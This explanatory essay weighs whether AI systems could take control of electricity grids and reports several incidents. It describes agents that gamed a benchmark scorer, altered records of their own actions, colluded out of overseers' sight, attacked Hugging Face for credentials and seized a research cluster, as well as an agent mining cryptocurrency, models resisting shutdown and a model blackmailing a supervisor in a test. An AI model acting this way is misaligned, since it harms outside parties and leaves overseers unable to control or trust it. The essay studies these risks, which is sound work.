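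In a formal analysis, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may not predict much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, control of a battery fleet is more useful than control of a data centre for steadying grid frequency, but less useful for proving theorems. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, a chance that an assistant in one utility's control room does not have.

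Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected in a 2019 article that the human urge to dominate comes from evolution, which AI systems never went through, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. The standard reply is Russell's example of the coffee machine, which needs no such urge because its task gives it a reason to stay on. LeCun's stronger argument is that engineers decide what to build. Omohundro's drives appear only if nobody counteracts them, so the central question is whether engineers can do so reliably.

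### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of real agents ran for days under weak supervision, on tasks that many of them could not complete. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 exercises, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. By the benchmark's own estimate, roughly 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. This was unintentional, and the agents were not told about it.

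OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents that it meant to work alone and without internet access. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at the company reviewing what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

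The agents were trying to get a good score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They then read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had got the flag in the intended way. So hundreds of them joined projects to fool the scorer by altering the target programs, the scoring process or the records of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

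OpenAI's version of the test never made that check. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first day, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that they did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The two investigations differ slightly on motive. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. METR puts more weight on understanding the scorer. It had software sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

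| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the AI model that did the sorting sometimes made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation. The table still fits both accounts, because the first two reasons overlap heavily.

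The third row bears most directly on the Resources premise. Two-thirds of the agents cited an interest in infrastructure or credentials that could serve many purposes. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and began to pursue access, information and other broadly useful capabilities for the group. Communicating also let them pool computing power from tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They took over a rented computing environment belonging to another company's customer, partly because it gave them better access to the internet. Cotra (2026), who took part in METR's investigation, writes in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often tried to improve the abilities of the "swarm" even when this did nothing for their own task.

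This looks much like what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Agents with a narrow goal, getting a good score on one exercise, gathered general-purpose resources that nobody had offered them. But those resources were passwords, network access and time on other people's computers, gathered over days for a test that would soon end. None of the agents is reported to have sought electricity or money.

Some agents in the record were willing to end their own runs for a goal they had picked up from the group, which fits badly with Omohundro's argument. That argument suggests that each agent would have protected its own run, in which case the larger projects would have made no progress. Agents that were running short of time agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. One agent with plenty of time left considered its own chances already ruined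 and decided that giving up the run was rational. A grid operator who expects a misaligned system to try to preserve itself could therefore look for the wrong warning signs.

The agents' reasoning also weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He points out that current language models understand moral limits, and he tested this by telling GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave good reasons. The Hugging Face agents often understood the limits too. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against reaching its goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent, which had no authority to do so, posted permission. A few withdrew, and one called the activity clearly unethical. But of the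 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it.

### How much of OpenAI's computing the agents took

Russell made a stronger claim about the incident at a conference in November. According to Hindustan Times, he said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" and that the agents took control of a large part of the company after the break-in. If he is right, agents have already seized computing power on a large scale.

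OpenAI gives a narrower account, in which agents gained full administrator access to one research cluster between 13 and 19 July. The cluster was a group of linked computers that supported the virtual machines used in the company's experiments. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data, its products or their availability. It does not give the size of the cluster. With administrator access, the agents could have redirected the computers, but access alone does not show that they did.

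Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked this part of the story. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, when the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network was just beginning. OpenAI has an interest in making the breach sound small, and Russell, who has warned about loss of control for years, may be inclined to describe it broadly. The published facts support the claim that agents briefly took control of a research cluster at a leading AI company, but they don't show that the agents ran a large part of the company's computing.

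### Negligence or misalignment

Some experts think the talk of rogue AI is misguided. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the incident negligence. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the same outlet that the agents did exactly what their training had taught them, in a test environment that no security engineer would have approved.

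There is plenty of evidence for negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these tests, and the company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In later experiments, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

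Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, had warned well before the incident that training AI systems to act as agents can give them goals nobody chose, including self-preservation. He has urged researchers to develop systems that explain and predict without acting. On this view, stronger containment is necessary but does not remove the cause. OpenAI partly agreed, concluding that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed network settings and searched for hidden files, and the training then reinforced this behavior.

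The two readings can both be correct, since one explains why the agents behaved as they did and the other explains why nobody stopped them. Misra's point that the agents only did what training had taught them offers little reassurance about a grid. The Resources premise can hold even when a machine acts as it was trained to, and a controller that has learned to collect passwords is just as dangerous if engineers can explain how it learned. The negligence reading also matters for utilities, because if OpenAI's own staff missed the signs for weeks, a power company that bought its assistant from a supplier would probably not have noticed them sooner.

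Cotra is much more alarmed than either camp. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company on its own computers. This is a personal forecast based on one incident, and she notes that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. Such copies would not need to seize a power station, because the company would keep paying for their electricity.

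### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In another case, researchers working with ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in December 2025 that it had begun doing things nobody had authorised. People often say that the agent diverted processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by using computers to solve puzzles.

Hindustan Times describes the behaviour as "attempts at crypto-mining", along with attempts to open hidden connections to outside computers. Even an attempt at mining uses processors for something their owner did not choose, whether or not it earns anything. But the newspaper does not say how many processors were involved, how many coins were earned, or what the agent would have spent them on. An agent that explores many actions during training may start a mining program without any plan, because such programs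 are common on the internet.

The ROME case therefore adds less to the Resources premise than its fame suggests. It comes from the developers' description of their own system, with no review comparable to METR's, which read the reasoning of more than 1,000 agents. It does show that agents had been reported misusing computers before the Hugging Face incident, and that the behaviour is not limited to one company.

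### How much electricity an AI system would need

To run more copies of itself, an AI system would first need chips, then electricity. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, told Gulf News that an AI could arrange to run on an outside provider's hardware, where its developer could not unplug it. It might pay for this with money from hacking or from holdings such as Bitcoin. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied in the same article that the best current models need massive data centres and that very few places in the world could host them.

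Suppose, for illustration, that one cabinet of AI chips, with its cooling, draws 150 kilowatts and can run 100 agents at once. The 1,200 agents on the message board would then need 12 cabinets, or 1.8 MW. That is as much as 900 of the modern homes in the earlier heating example, and control-room operators would not notice it. A million agents would need 1,500 MW, more than any single AI data centre could have supplied in September 2026, when the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW.

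Even that is small compared with a country's demand. US power plants generate roughly 4,300 terawatt-hours a year, which is an average load of about 490,000 MW. Colossus 2 at full power would take about 0.2 percent of it. An AI system could run a very large number of copies without causing a blackout in any city, as long as the electricity came from the whole network.

A large data centre can leave other users short of power where lines limit how much can reach one place. Suppose a district can import at most 2,000 MW on a cold evening, when its homes and shops need 1,500 MW and a data centre the size of Colossus 2 needs 946 MW. The district is short by 446 MW. Sharing the shortage in proportion to demand would cut everyone's power by about 18 percent, but if the dispatch system protected the data centre, the homes and shops would lose about 30 percent.

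Over a larger area the effect is weaker. In a network with 100,000 MW of demand, a shortage of 5,000 MW would cut every customer's supply by 5 percent if they shared it equally. If data centres made up 10 percent of demand, about what CSIS expects for the United States, and were exempt from the cuts, the other customers would lose about 5.6 percent. That is unfair, and some people would suffer, but it is much less severe than cities losing power for weeks. Diversion alone could do that much damage only if data centres used a far larger share of the supply than they do now, or if the diversion disturbed the network enough to start a cascade of failures.

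A system that controls a grid but owns no computers has even less to gain, because it can't use spare electricity to run more copies of itself without chips. This makes one part of the opening scenario less likely than the rest. An agent trying to run more copies of itself would be more likely to look for passwords to a cloud provider, as the Hugging Face agents did, than to take over a power station. The exception would be a system that already had plenty of chips but too little electricity to run them.

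### When people hand over the resources

People are already directing large amounts of electricity to AI. Companies order data centres because they expect to earn money from them, utilities connect them because they are paying customers, and governments compete to attract them. None of this fits the Resources premise, even if it raises household bills, because the AI systems did not request the power.

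The 2026 pause in approvals in Texas is a useful test of whether people still decide where electricity goes. They do if they can hold up new data centres when the grid can't keep pace. However, a pause on new sites doesn't take electricity from those already running, and each one that opens creates customers, jobs and tax revenue that make the next one harder to refuse. That pressure comes from people with interests of their own, and would exist even if every AI system were perfectly obedient.

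It becomes harder to judge whether a system is gathering resources for itself when AI takes part in the decisions. Utilities plan new lines and power stations from forecasts of demand, and they increasingly use AI to make those forecasts. Suppose a planning assistant that runs in a data centre overestimates how much electricity data centres will need. The utility builds accordingly, and the extra capacity makes it cheaper to run more assistants. The overestimate may be an ordinary error, or the assistant may have learned to inflate its forecasts because doing so brought it more computing. An observer who looked only at the flow of power could not tell which. To find out, the utility would need a second forecast from people or software with nothing to gain from the result.

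## Whether people could take the grid back

The common reply to the scenario is that people would simply switch the AI system off. In a 1951 radio talk quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Cutting power to a whole region would cause much of the harm that grid operators were trying to prevent, but they would rarely need to do this. An AI system can affect a grid only through commands to equipment, so staff who can block those commands have taken the grid back, even if the software is still running.

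### Switching off, layer by layer

How staff would block the commands depends on the layer of control.

| Layer | How to remove the AI system | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Restore the settings from a copy that the system could not edit | The relays, acting on local readings |
| Governors | Usually nothing to remove | The governors |
| Automatic generation control | Suspend its signals to power plants | Governors steady the frequency while staff phone the plants |
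| Dispatch | Return to a conventional solver or the last sound schedule | Control room staff and plant owners |
| Large batteries and household devices | The company that runs them stops its program, or owners disconnect them | Default settings on each device, if the maker provided any |
| Scheduling | Stop using its plans | Staff with older forecasting programs |

Most relays don't need AI and would keep working if every AI system on the network disappeared. An overcurrent relay trips when the current passes a set limit. A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it, and trips if the two differ. A distance relay divides voltage by current to estimate how far away a fault is. If it measures 60,000 volts and 3,000 amperes, the result is 20 ohms, which puts the fault 50 kilometres away on a line with 0.4 ohms per kilometre. However, relays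 are designed to protect equipment, and they can black out customers when they trip. A relay with a bad setting will also trip at the wrong moment, whether a person or an AI system entered the setting.

People can take back dispatch fairly easily if the utility has kept its old solver. Devices at the edge of the grid are harder to take back. A control room cannot make 400,000 home batteries reject commands from the company that runs them, and nobody may have decided what the batteries should do when they lose contact with that company.

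Manual operation means that people open and close switches and set the output of power plants themselves. They can do this from the control room or, if they no longer trust its computers, on site. They need crews who know the equipment, diagrams that do not come from the AI system, and phones or radios that work without mains power. The work is slow. Suppose a company has 500 substations and 50 crews, and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive. Each crew would have to make ten visits, which would take nearly seven hours. Staff would also keep power flows well below the lines' limits to leave room for mistakes, which costs money and might mean cutting off some customers.

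Ukraine's distribution companies did something like this after the cyberattack of 2015. Their staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do so because the equipment could still be operated by hand and the companies still employed people who knew how to use it.

### Restarting after a collapse

In a cascade as fast as the one in Spain and Portugal, nobody could remove an AI system in time to save the network. Staff would then need to carry out a black start, which means using plants that need no outside power to restart the grid after a total blackout.

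Most large power stations cannot start without electricity for their pumps, fans and controls. Staff therefore begin with a plant that can, often a hydroelectric station or a gas turbine with its own batteries or diesel generator. They use it to energise a line to a larger station, start that one, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that the generators have a steady load.

Staff have to reconnect customers in small blocks because a large block would lower the frequency too far. At the typical governor sensitivity, a change in load equal to a generator's full capacity shifts the frequency by 3 Hz. If 200 MW of plant is running and staff connect 10 MW of customers, the frequency settles about 0.15 Hz lower. If they connect 100 MW at once, it settles about 1.5 Hz lower, which is enough for under-frequency relays to start disconnecting customers again. Homes that have gone cold also draw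 more power than usual at first, because all their heaters come on together. Once several restarted areas are stable, staff match their frequency and voltage and join them.

Spain and Portugal did all this in less than a day in 2025, using hydroelectric stations and, in Spain's case, power from France and Morocco. After an AI incident, staff would also need to be sure that the system could no longer send commands before they reconnected anything. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls this threat neutralisation and warns that lifting emergency measures without it brings the original danger back. His example is a system that has hidden copies of itself on household devices, ready to restart when the news reports that the emergency is over. That is speculative, but a password that staff forgot to change, or a second account, could cause the same problem on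 a smaller scale.

### The off-switch game

An AI system could stop staff from removing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple game-theory model to work out when a system would have reason not to disable its off switch.

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot can act immediately, turn itself off, or announce what it plans to do and let the person decide. Its aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose a grid controller is considering whether to disconnect a line, and the action is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

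act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

shut down: 0

wait for a well-informed operator: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the operator will stop the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that the robot never gains by bypassing the switch if the person always chooses well. If the robot also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, it does strictly better by leaving the person in charge.

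The case for waiting weakens when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the operator judges correctly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × q × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − q) × (−10) = 10q − 4

This is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6, which is the controller's own chance of being right if it acts. The same comparison applies whenever the possible gain and loss are equal. A controller that is 99 percent sure of itself would therefore override an operator who is right 98 percent of the time, which is dangerous if the controller's confidence is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that overriding people is sometimes right, and say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

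Designers could make the system less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a grid controller does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between too much certainty and too little. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds signals between the players and proves that if the person's judgement is imperfect, the robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty. It therefore advises against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

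### Decisions that cannot wait

The original game has no penalty for waiting, but on a grid waiting can be very harmful. If the example above included a penalty of 5 for waiting, waiting would yield 1 instead of 6, and the controller would do better by acting. Any penalty above 4 has the same effect. When a network may collapse within half a minute, the time a person needs to read a screen could easily justify a penalty that large. Even a controller that completely shared its operators' aims would then act without waiting for them.

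Engineers can reduce the harm from waiting. If ordinary automation and a reserve of charged batteries can hold the network steady for two minutes, waiting might subtract 1 from the payoff instead of 5. The payoff would then be 5, and the controller would wait. Whether an AI system defers to people may therefore depend as much on the equipment around it as on its design.

Where no person can react in time, the shutoff has to be automatic. Gruetzemacher recommends mechanisms like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor when readings leave safe limits. On a grid, such a device could cut the AI system's command link when the system sends too many orders in a minute, and hand control to conventional automation. If the device fails, it should leave the link disconnected. However, emergencies also require many orders in a minute, so the device might disconnect a useful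 controller just when the grid needs it.

The game leaves a larger problem unsolved, because its robot aims only to serve the person, while the Ends premise is about systems that have come to pursue something else. A controller that has learned to reduce demand has no reason to treat a stop order as evidence about what is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that if the robot had another way to find out what the person wanted, it might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

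### Whether current models resist shutdown

Companies do not build today's language models on this theory, so researchers have to test how the models respond to a shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the most comprehensive test he knows of. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

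Instructions changed the result a great deal. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when they told it to comply even if that interrupted the task, and to 2 percent when they told it that this instruction took priority over everything else.

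Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment with three leading models and clearer wording. Resistance disappeared when they explained that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more on hearing that.

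Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he argues that this is weak evidence about catastrophes because the task was harmless, there was only one study, and nearly all the persistent resistance came from one model. He is probably right that the test does not reveal a survival drive. The models had instructions to finish a task, and nothing indicated that the shutdown mattered more. They are also old by now, and the result may not hold for newer models.

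The DeepMind result is less comforting for a grid. In an emergency, an operator may send a stop order without explanation while the system is in the middle of a task. If the system ignored 2 percent of such orders, about ten would fail each year at a utility that issued 500. A stop order should therefore not depend on the model's compliance. A physical switch that disconnects the AI system from the equipment works however the model interprets the message.

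A system could also try to prevent a shutdown by pressuring the person in charge of it. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Researchers had invented the situation, so the test doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The result is still a reason not to give a control-room assistant access to the staff's private messages.

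### Training systems not to mind

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its efforts to protect or press the button, not about the efforts themselves.

Thorstad replies that the proof ignores how a request to stop could change what the agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes might likewise prefer to stay on, but prefer to obey when someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence, because an operator who urgently wants a controller off probably knows of a danger that the controller has missed. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which works only for an agent that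 already cares about what people want.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried another approach, which is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Their measure of neutrality is:

neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the agent's run has a particular length, and the sum covers all possible lengths. If a run can last two steps or five, an agent that makes both lengths equally likely scores 1, the maximum, while one that runs for five steps 90 percent of the time scores about 0.47. In simple puzzles where agents moved around a board collecting coins, the trained agents came close to the maximum neutrality score and still collected coins efficiently whatever the length of their run.

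Thorstad objects that such an agent may end its run early even when a longer one would collect far more coins, and that there is no limit to how much it could lose this way. A grid controller of this kind would stop in the middle of a storm as readily as it would keep running. A utility could tolerate that only if it had conventional automation ready to take over.

### When switching off costs too much

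A working off switch is of little use if people depend on the machine too much to dare press it. Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a society has destroyed most of its machines out of fear. One of its thinkers argues that people already depend on machines so completely that they would soon die out without them. Gruetzemacher notes that the machines in the book never take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it is too late to stop it.

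Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in a magazine essay in 2000. He quoted a prediction that people will let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. People would not have handed over power deliberately or lost it to a revolt. Joy had found the prediction quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only afterwards that it came from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

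The modern form of the argument is called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. About 60 percent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI systems replaced most workers, companies and governments would have less reason to look after them, and people would be less able to object because they would have less money and could hold fewer strikes. This could happen without any AI system planning it.

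Several of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would affect a power company. Firms that insist on close human supervision may lose business to firms that do not. Software can be copied, while a good control-room operator takes years to train. Employers and young people may also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. A utility could therefore run short of people who can operate a network by hand before the software can run it without them.

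The effect on a decision to switch off can be large. Suppose staff suspect an AI system of a fault that will cause $50 billion of damage if they are right, and that switching it off would prevent all of it. They should switch it off if

probability that they are right × $50 billion > cost of switching off

If manual operation would cost $2 billion, a suspicion of 4 percent is enough to justify switching the system off. Suppose that ten years later the grid relies on millions of batteries that nobody can coordinate by hand, and switching off would cost $20 billion. The staff would then need to be 40 percent sure, and they would probably understand the system less well than before. These figures are invented, but they show how people could lose the practical ability to stop a system while keeping both the switch and the authority to use it.

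Kulveit and colleagues also describe a more extreme outcome, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Households might then struggle to afford electricity even while the economy grew quickly. That goes well beyond the grid scenario, and it would require changes in ownership and law that nobody could miss.

### Replies to the dependence argument

People might notice that they were losing control and object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse, as if nobody would organise against a loss of influence. He follows the historian Alex Roland in saying that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. But he also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

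The history of the grid partly supports him. After the 2003 blackout, the US Congress replaced voluntary reliability standards with mandatory ones, and in 2026 Texas paused approvals for new data centres. But the blackout was impossible to overlook, while a slow loss of skill causes no such event until someone needs the skill. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, making organised resistance harder.

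Large grids also already depend on computers to run efficiently, yet few people would say that computers have taken control of them. Control depends on whether the operator can replace the particular program that has gone wrong. A utility that depends on AI in general could still switch off a faulty controller if it had another one ready from a different supplier, just as it keeps a spare transformer. This seems the best answer to the dependence argument, but it fails if both controllers rely on the same underlying model or if only one company's product can handle the network. A company under pressure is also likely to cut spending on a second system that hardly ever runs.

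### What AI systems need from the grid

An AI system that needed its computers to stay on would have a reason to keep the grid running, which makes a deliberate, lasting blackout less likely. But it might supply only its own data centre and the plants and lines that feed it, so other customers could still lose power. This reasoning also assumes that the system would try to preserve itself, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up their own runs to help others.

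AI systems also depend on electricity, which gives people some leverage over them. Gruetzemacher lists power among five things an AI system would need to survive on a global scale, along with data centres, networks, robots and factories. His measures range from mild ones, such as disconnecting one data centre, to extreme ones, such as shutting down power across whole countries. He would reserve a shutdown on that scale for cases where humanity was about to lose control for good, because it could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

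Cutting a data centre's grid supply is a less effective way to stop an AI system than it seems, because large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, and some have their own power stations. The computers might run for a day or more without grid power. If the AI system itself ran the grid, staff would also have to open the breaker by hand at the substation.

Cutting power to the developer's building would not stop an AI system that had copies running on rented hardware elsewhere, a scenario Anthony Aguirre fears. He told Gulf News that the people paying for the hardware might not know the system was there. John Thickstun objects that very few places could host the best models, which limits this risk for now.

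The location of an AI system's copies matters less for a grid than in most loss-of-control scenarios, because a copy in another country can't open a breaker in Ohio without a connection to it. An operator who can cut all outside links to the control network, and run the grid without them, does not have to find every copy. A company that has moved its dispatch software to a cloud provider may no longer be able to run without those links.

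### Rehearsing a response

RAND has tested how officials might handle a much larger emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played senior US national security officials for two hours. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

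In the exercise's opening scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The players struggled most with not knowing who the attacker was. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI system, they would have to cooperate with China to lock down networks, and they could not do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

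The players in every run wanted to shut down the affected equipment but doubted that the government could do so selectively. They did not know which systems were most at risk, what to unplug first or how to reach the companies that owned the equipment. Some wanted shutdown switches physically built into it, and the discussions also suggested a need for manual backups. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can themselves damage a power grid. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI system that had spread so widely.

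That pessimism is weak evidence of how likely such an event is, because the designers had decided in advance that the agents would escape and spread. The exercise is better evidence about preparation, but it is limited even there. The participants came mainly from security and economic departments, RAND and other research organisations, and Smith and colleagues do not mention any grid operators. An engineer who had practised a black start might have answered some questions that the officials could not.

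In a separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked at existing plans. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response and no agreement on which warning signs to look for. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that ordinary firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough. They recommend that developers write down who must act at each stage and rehearse those roles regularly, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents.

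Grid operators have more definite emergency rules than AI companies do. They have agreed on the frequencies at which relays cut off customers, and on which plant starts first after a blackout. An AI system in the control room would need equally definite rules about which readings or behaviour lead to its removal, and about who can order the removal without asking a manager.

### What the law requires

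The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch. It classes AI systems used as safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The design must also help those people remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

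An amending law has delayed these duties for systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Their scope is also uncertain. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that monitored a substation for fire would fit that description. One that ran dispatch might not, because the grid could not function without dispatch. If regulators read the text that way, the rules would not cover the system with the most control over the grid.

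Montana has a law on the same subject, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which is often described inaccurately. The version its sponsor introduced in January 2025 required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It also required them to review and test a plan every year for running the facility without the AI.

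Legislators removed both requirements before the governor signed the bill on 16 April. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment took out the shutdown mandate. The confusion probably comes from the bill's old short title. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the law as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

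The version in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a risk management policy. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised standard, though a plan written to meet federal rules is enough. The company has to develop it after deploying the system, so the AI may be running the equipment before any policy exists. The duty covers only AI that makes "a consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the Montana Legislature did not define that phrase in the Act. A Montana utility could therefore comply without ever trying to run its network with the AI switched off.

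## How much harm would follow

The Harm premise is that the result would be catastrophic, but losing control of a grid could cause anything from an outage on a few streets to a national blackout lasting weeks. The table lists five outcomes in order of severity.

| Outcome | Nearest real event | What an AI system would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Local outage | Ukraine, 2015 | Send a few wrong orders on one company's network |
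| Regional blackout of hours | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Push a strained network into a cascade, or fail to stop one |
| National blackout of weeks | Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017 | Cause a collapse and then prevent a restart, or leave vital equipment beyond quick repair |
| Lasting loss of human power over essential systems | None | Keep control of several kinds of infrastructure and outlast every attempt to replace it |
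| Human extinction | None | Kill even those people who depend on no grid |

### Two real blackouts

Texas came close to the third outcome in February 2021. In a severe cold spell, power plants froze or ran short of gas just as heating demand peaked. ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect 20,000 MW of demand, the largest cut of its kind in US history, according to the joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds from exposure to cold. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion.

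Those disconnections prevented a wider blackout. Frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, and if it had stayed there for nine, many more power plants would have disconnected to protect their equipment. ERCOT's managers later said that a total collapse could have lasted for weeks or months. Several of the plants they would have used to restart the grid were failing in the cold. A controller designed to keep as many homes supplied as possible at every moment might have delayed the cuts and lost the whole network.

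The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal affected far more people for much less time. More than 50 million people lost power at 12:33. The high-voltage network was working again by about midnight in Portugal and 4 a.m. in Spain. Trains stopped with about 35,000 passengers on board, and many mobile phones lost their signal within hours. Press reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, from causes including generator fumes and a candle fire. Spain's main employers' association estimated the cost at €1.6 billion.

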